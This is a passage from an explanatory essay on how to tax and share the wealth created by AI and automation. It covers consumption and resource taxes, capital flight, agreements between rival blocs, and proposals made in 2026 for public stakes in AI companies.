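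### Why a flat consumption tax would not be enough

A flat tax on consumption, with the revenue shared equally, would avoid most of the harm to growth. It takes the same fraction of spending every year, so it gives people no reason to spend now instead of saving. It would also narrow the gap in what people can buy.

The tax would do much less to spread ownership of capital. The first family in the example spends only a tenth of its income, and the tax doesn't apply to the rest, so its wealth grows as fast as before. If the second family spends its payments, the first is still 110 times as rich after a century. The second family could narrow the gap by saving some of the money. But Trammell and Patel expect capital to end up completely concentrated despite the tax if large investors keep earning higher returns than small ones.

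A consumption tax with higher rates for bigger spenders would come closer to taxing capital, since people invest to spend eventually. However, the rich could delay spending until a friendlier government lowered the rates, and they would keep control of the capital while they waited.

### Why land and resource taxes raise too little

A tax on land or minerals doesn't harm growth or drive the asset abroad, because owners can't make less land or move it. But the tax can't exceed what the land earns. If a field brings in $100 a year and the tax is $101, nobody will want to own it.

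Trammell and Patel put natural resources' share of world income at about 5 per cent, leaving out most of the value of city land. If a government took all of that 5 per cent and shared it equally, a Gini coefficient of 0.95 would fall only to about 0.90, assuming people owned resources in the same pattern as other capital.

Resource taxes could still keep people out of poverty in a very rich economy, even though they raise too little to limit inequality. Five per cent of American output is now about $1.6 trillion, or $4,800 a person. If output per person rose tenfold and the share stayed the same, the payment would be $48,000. The share might also rise in the distant future, once factories and solar panels have filled most of the available land.

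### How quickly capital could leave

Capital moves between countries more easily than people do, which is probably the main reason governments tax income from capital more lightly than wages. Owners can move capital abroad by building their next machines there, without shipping the ones they already have.

Suppose two countries each have 100 units of capital, which earn a return of r a year. One country raises its tax, and investors put all the returns from both countries into the other. After t years, the total is 200(1 + r)^t, and the high-tax country still has 100. The low-tax country has twice as much when the total reaches 300, which happens when

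(1 + r)^t = 1.5

At a return of 5 per cent, this takes about eight years and four months. At 100 per cent, it takes seven months, so a government could lose its lead before it passes its next budget.

This calculation assumes that machines never wear out. If they lose 30 per cent of their value a year, as graphics chips do, and still earn an ordinary return of 5 per cent after replacement costs, the high-tax country has 70 left after one year. The total has grown to 210, so the other country has 140, twice as much.

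Automation would also give investors more places to invest. A factory that needs skilled workers has to be near them, but one run by robots could operate in a nearly empty country, in international waters or eventually in space.

Today, large countries can punish tax havens at little cost to themselves. Trammell and Patel give the example of a 2010 American law that threatened foreign banks with a 30 per cent tax on payments from the United States if they did not report American customers. Switzerland gave up its banking secrecy. Tax havens are vulnerable to such threats because their small populations keep their economies small. If robots removed that limit, a haven that attracted most of the world's new capital might outgrow the countries trying to punish it.

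### Agreement between rival blocs

If every country taxed capital at the same rate, owners would gain nothing by moving it abroad. Trammell and Patel therefore think a lasting tax on capital needs strong international agreement. Governments would have to share records of who owns what and punish any country that offered a lower rate.

Rival blocs make it harder to spread ownership and income through taxes, because each wants to grow faster than the other. Suppose two blocs start at the same size, and a tax slows one bloc's growth to 4 per cent a year while the other grows at 9 per cent. After 20 years, the taxed bloc will be 39 per cent as large as the other. A government that feared an attack would be reluctant to accept such a tax, even if no capital left the country. Threats would also be less effective, since a bloc that has already stopped selling chips to its rival can't use the threat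 of a ban to put pressure on it.

Agreement within a bloc is more plausible. Limits on investment in the rival bloc would remove one way for owners to avoid taxes, and the leading country could restrict access to its chips to countries that adopt a minimum tax. But the bloc would still have to accept slower growth than a rival that taxed less. Trammell and Patel hope that AI might help governments check each other's tax records and make believable promises, though they call this hope tenuous.

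### What governments and companies proposed in 2026

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the most ambitious American proposal in June. The bill's summary, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, says AI companies with annual AI sales of at least $200 million would hand over half their shares to a public fund. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from his office, says the fund would be worth an estimated $7 trillion. It would pay out 5 per cent a year, or $350 billion, just over $1,000 for each American. Employees' pay and benefits now total about $16 trillion a year, so the payout would initially replace only about 2 per cent of them.

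The bill was unlikely to pass under Republicans, as Mollenkamp (2026) reported in *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*. Companies or shareholders could also challenge the forced transfer as unconstitutional, according to the Congressional Research Service, cited in IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026). But 69 per cent of Americans supported taking half of AI companies' stock for a public fund, according to a survey covered in Stanciuc's *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms* (2026).

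President Trump has also talked about giving the public a "partnership" in AI companies, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*. His plan had no legal mechanism in June, according to Stan's *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (2026), and by July the government had released no details of its talks with the companies. Even if the government got the shares, people might not get the income. Income from the shares the government already owns goes back to it without any defined use, according to Fortune (2026).

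In April, OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund, dividends for citizens and taxes on automated work (The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026)). The company called these ideas "early and exploratory" in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026). By July it had reportedly discussed giving the US government a 5 per cent stake, according to Abdullahi's *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (2026). At a valuation of $850 billion, the stake would be worth $42.5 billion, or about $125 for each American. Paying out 5 per cent of that value annually would give each American about $6 a year.

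Anthropic has suggested national funds with stakes in AI, as the summary of Sanders's bill notes. In August, the British MP Liam Byrne called for a National AI Dividend Fund in *A Piece of the Machine* (2026).

In November, California voters rejected Proposition 40, a one-time 5 per cent tax on most of billionaires' wealth, including their stakes in companies, according to Kaplow's *California voters defeat billionaire tax proposal that divided Democrats* (2026). The tax would have applied to billionaires who lived in the state at the beginning of 2026, so they could not have escaped it by leaving later, though the California Budget & Policy Center expected a court challenge to this rule. Opponents outspent supporters by more than ten to one, as CalMatters' *California voters reject Prop 40 billionaire tax* (2026) reports. The union behind the measure plans to try again in 2028.

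The state vote suggests that people who would lose from redistribution can spend heavily to oppose it, and that support in a survey may fade during a campaign. But one state's vote doesn't show how Americans would vote on a national fund.

### Who would control the public's shares

Sanders's fund would have seven commissioners, nominated by the president from a list supplied by Congress and confirmed by the Senate. They would vote the fund's shares to block decisions they thought harmed the public. This would give citizens some influence through elections, but it would also give a few officials control of a large stake in every leading AI company. A president who captured the commission could use it to influence all of those companies at once. The commissioners would have a duty to promote competition, though the fund would earn more if its companies avoided price wars.

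A fund that owns half of a company's equity also doesn't always have half the votes. Because of Anthropic's special share, a fund that took half of all the company's other shares would have only about a quarter of the votes, unless the law also changed the special share's rights.

*Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies* (Kimball, 2026) objects that public ownership would give the government a reason to make sure AI companies never failed. The bill forbids the fund to bail them out, but Congress could do so with other money. *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) suggests that AI companies may want the government to own stakes in them partly as insurance against regulation. Kimball's objection is strongest for a fund that holds only AI shares. A fund that held shares across the whole economy would depend less on any one industry, and would also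 gain when AI made other companies more profitable.

Critics told The Center Square that the Sanders bill would push AI companies abroad. The bill would still apply its tax to a company that moved offshore if its management stayed in the United States or most of its shareholders remained the same. That might cover a company that only changed its address, but it would do little to stop investors from putting new money into a foreign competitor.

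ImpactAlpha's *Designing broad-based ownership of AI to share power along with wealth* argues that basic income and central funds both leave concentrated power unchecked. It proposes that driverless taxi companies be required, as a condition of their operating permits, to pay part of their fares into a trust run by the drivers they replace. The companies would find this hard to avoid because their taxis have to be in the same city as their passengers. But the approach would help only people whose jobs had been taken over by an equally obvious replacement.

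*Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) proposes that journalists, researchers and artists bargain together over the use of their work to build AI. This could give them a say as well as an income, as long as AI companies still need new work from people.

### People outside the country that taxes AI

Most proposals would pay only the citizens of the country that taxes the AI companies, even though those companies earn money worldwide. If Sanders's fund shared its $350 billion with everyone on Earth, each person would get about $43 a year. American voters would have to give up nearly all of their $1,000, and it is hard to see why they would agree. Trammell and Patel think payments between countries would become more valuable if automation ended catch-up growth, but they consider such payments even more utopian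 than a global tax on capital.

Other countries could tax the AI services that their residents buy. This works better than taxing mobile capital, because the customers stay where they are. But a country that depends on one foreign supplier might have to drop the tax.

Governments could also buy shares in foreign AI companies, which would entitle them to dividends wherever the companies moved. Norway's sovereign wealth fund already invests the country's oil money abroad. However, the poorest countries have little to invest, and foreign shareholders can't vote in the country whose courts protect their property. Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of Russia's reserves after it invaded Ukraine in 2022, and a bloc could freeze a rival's AI shares in the same way.
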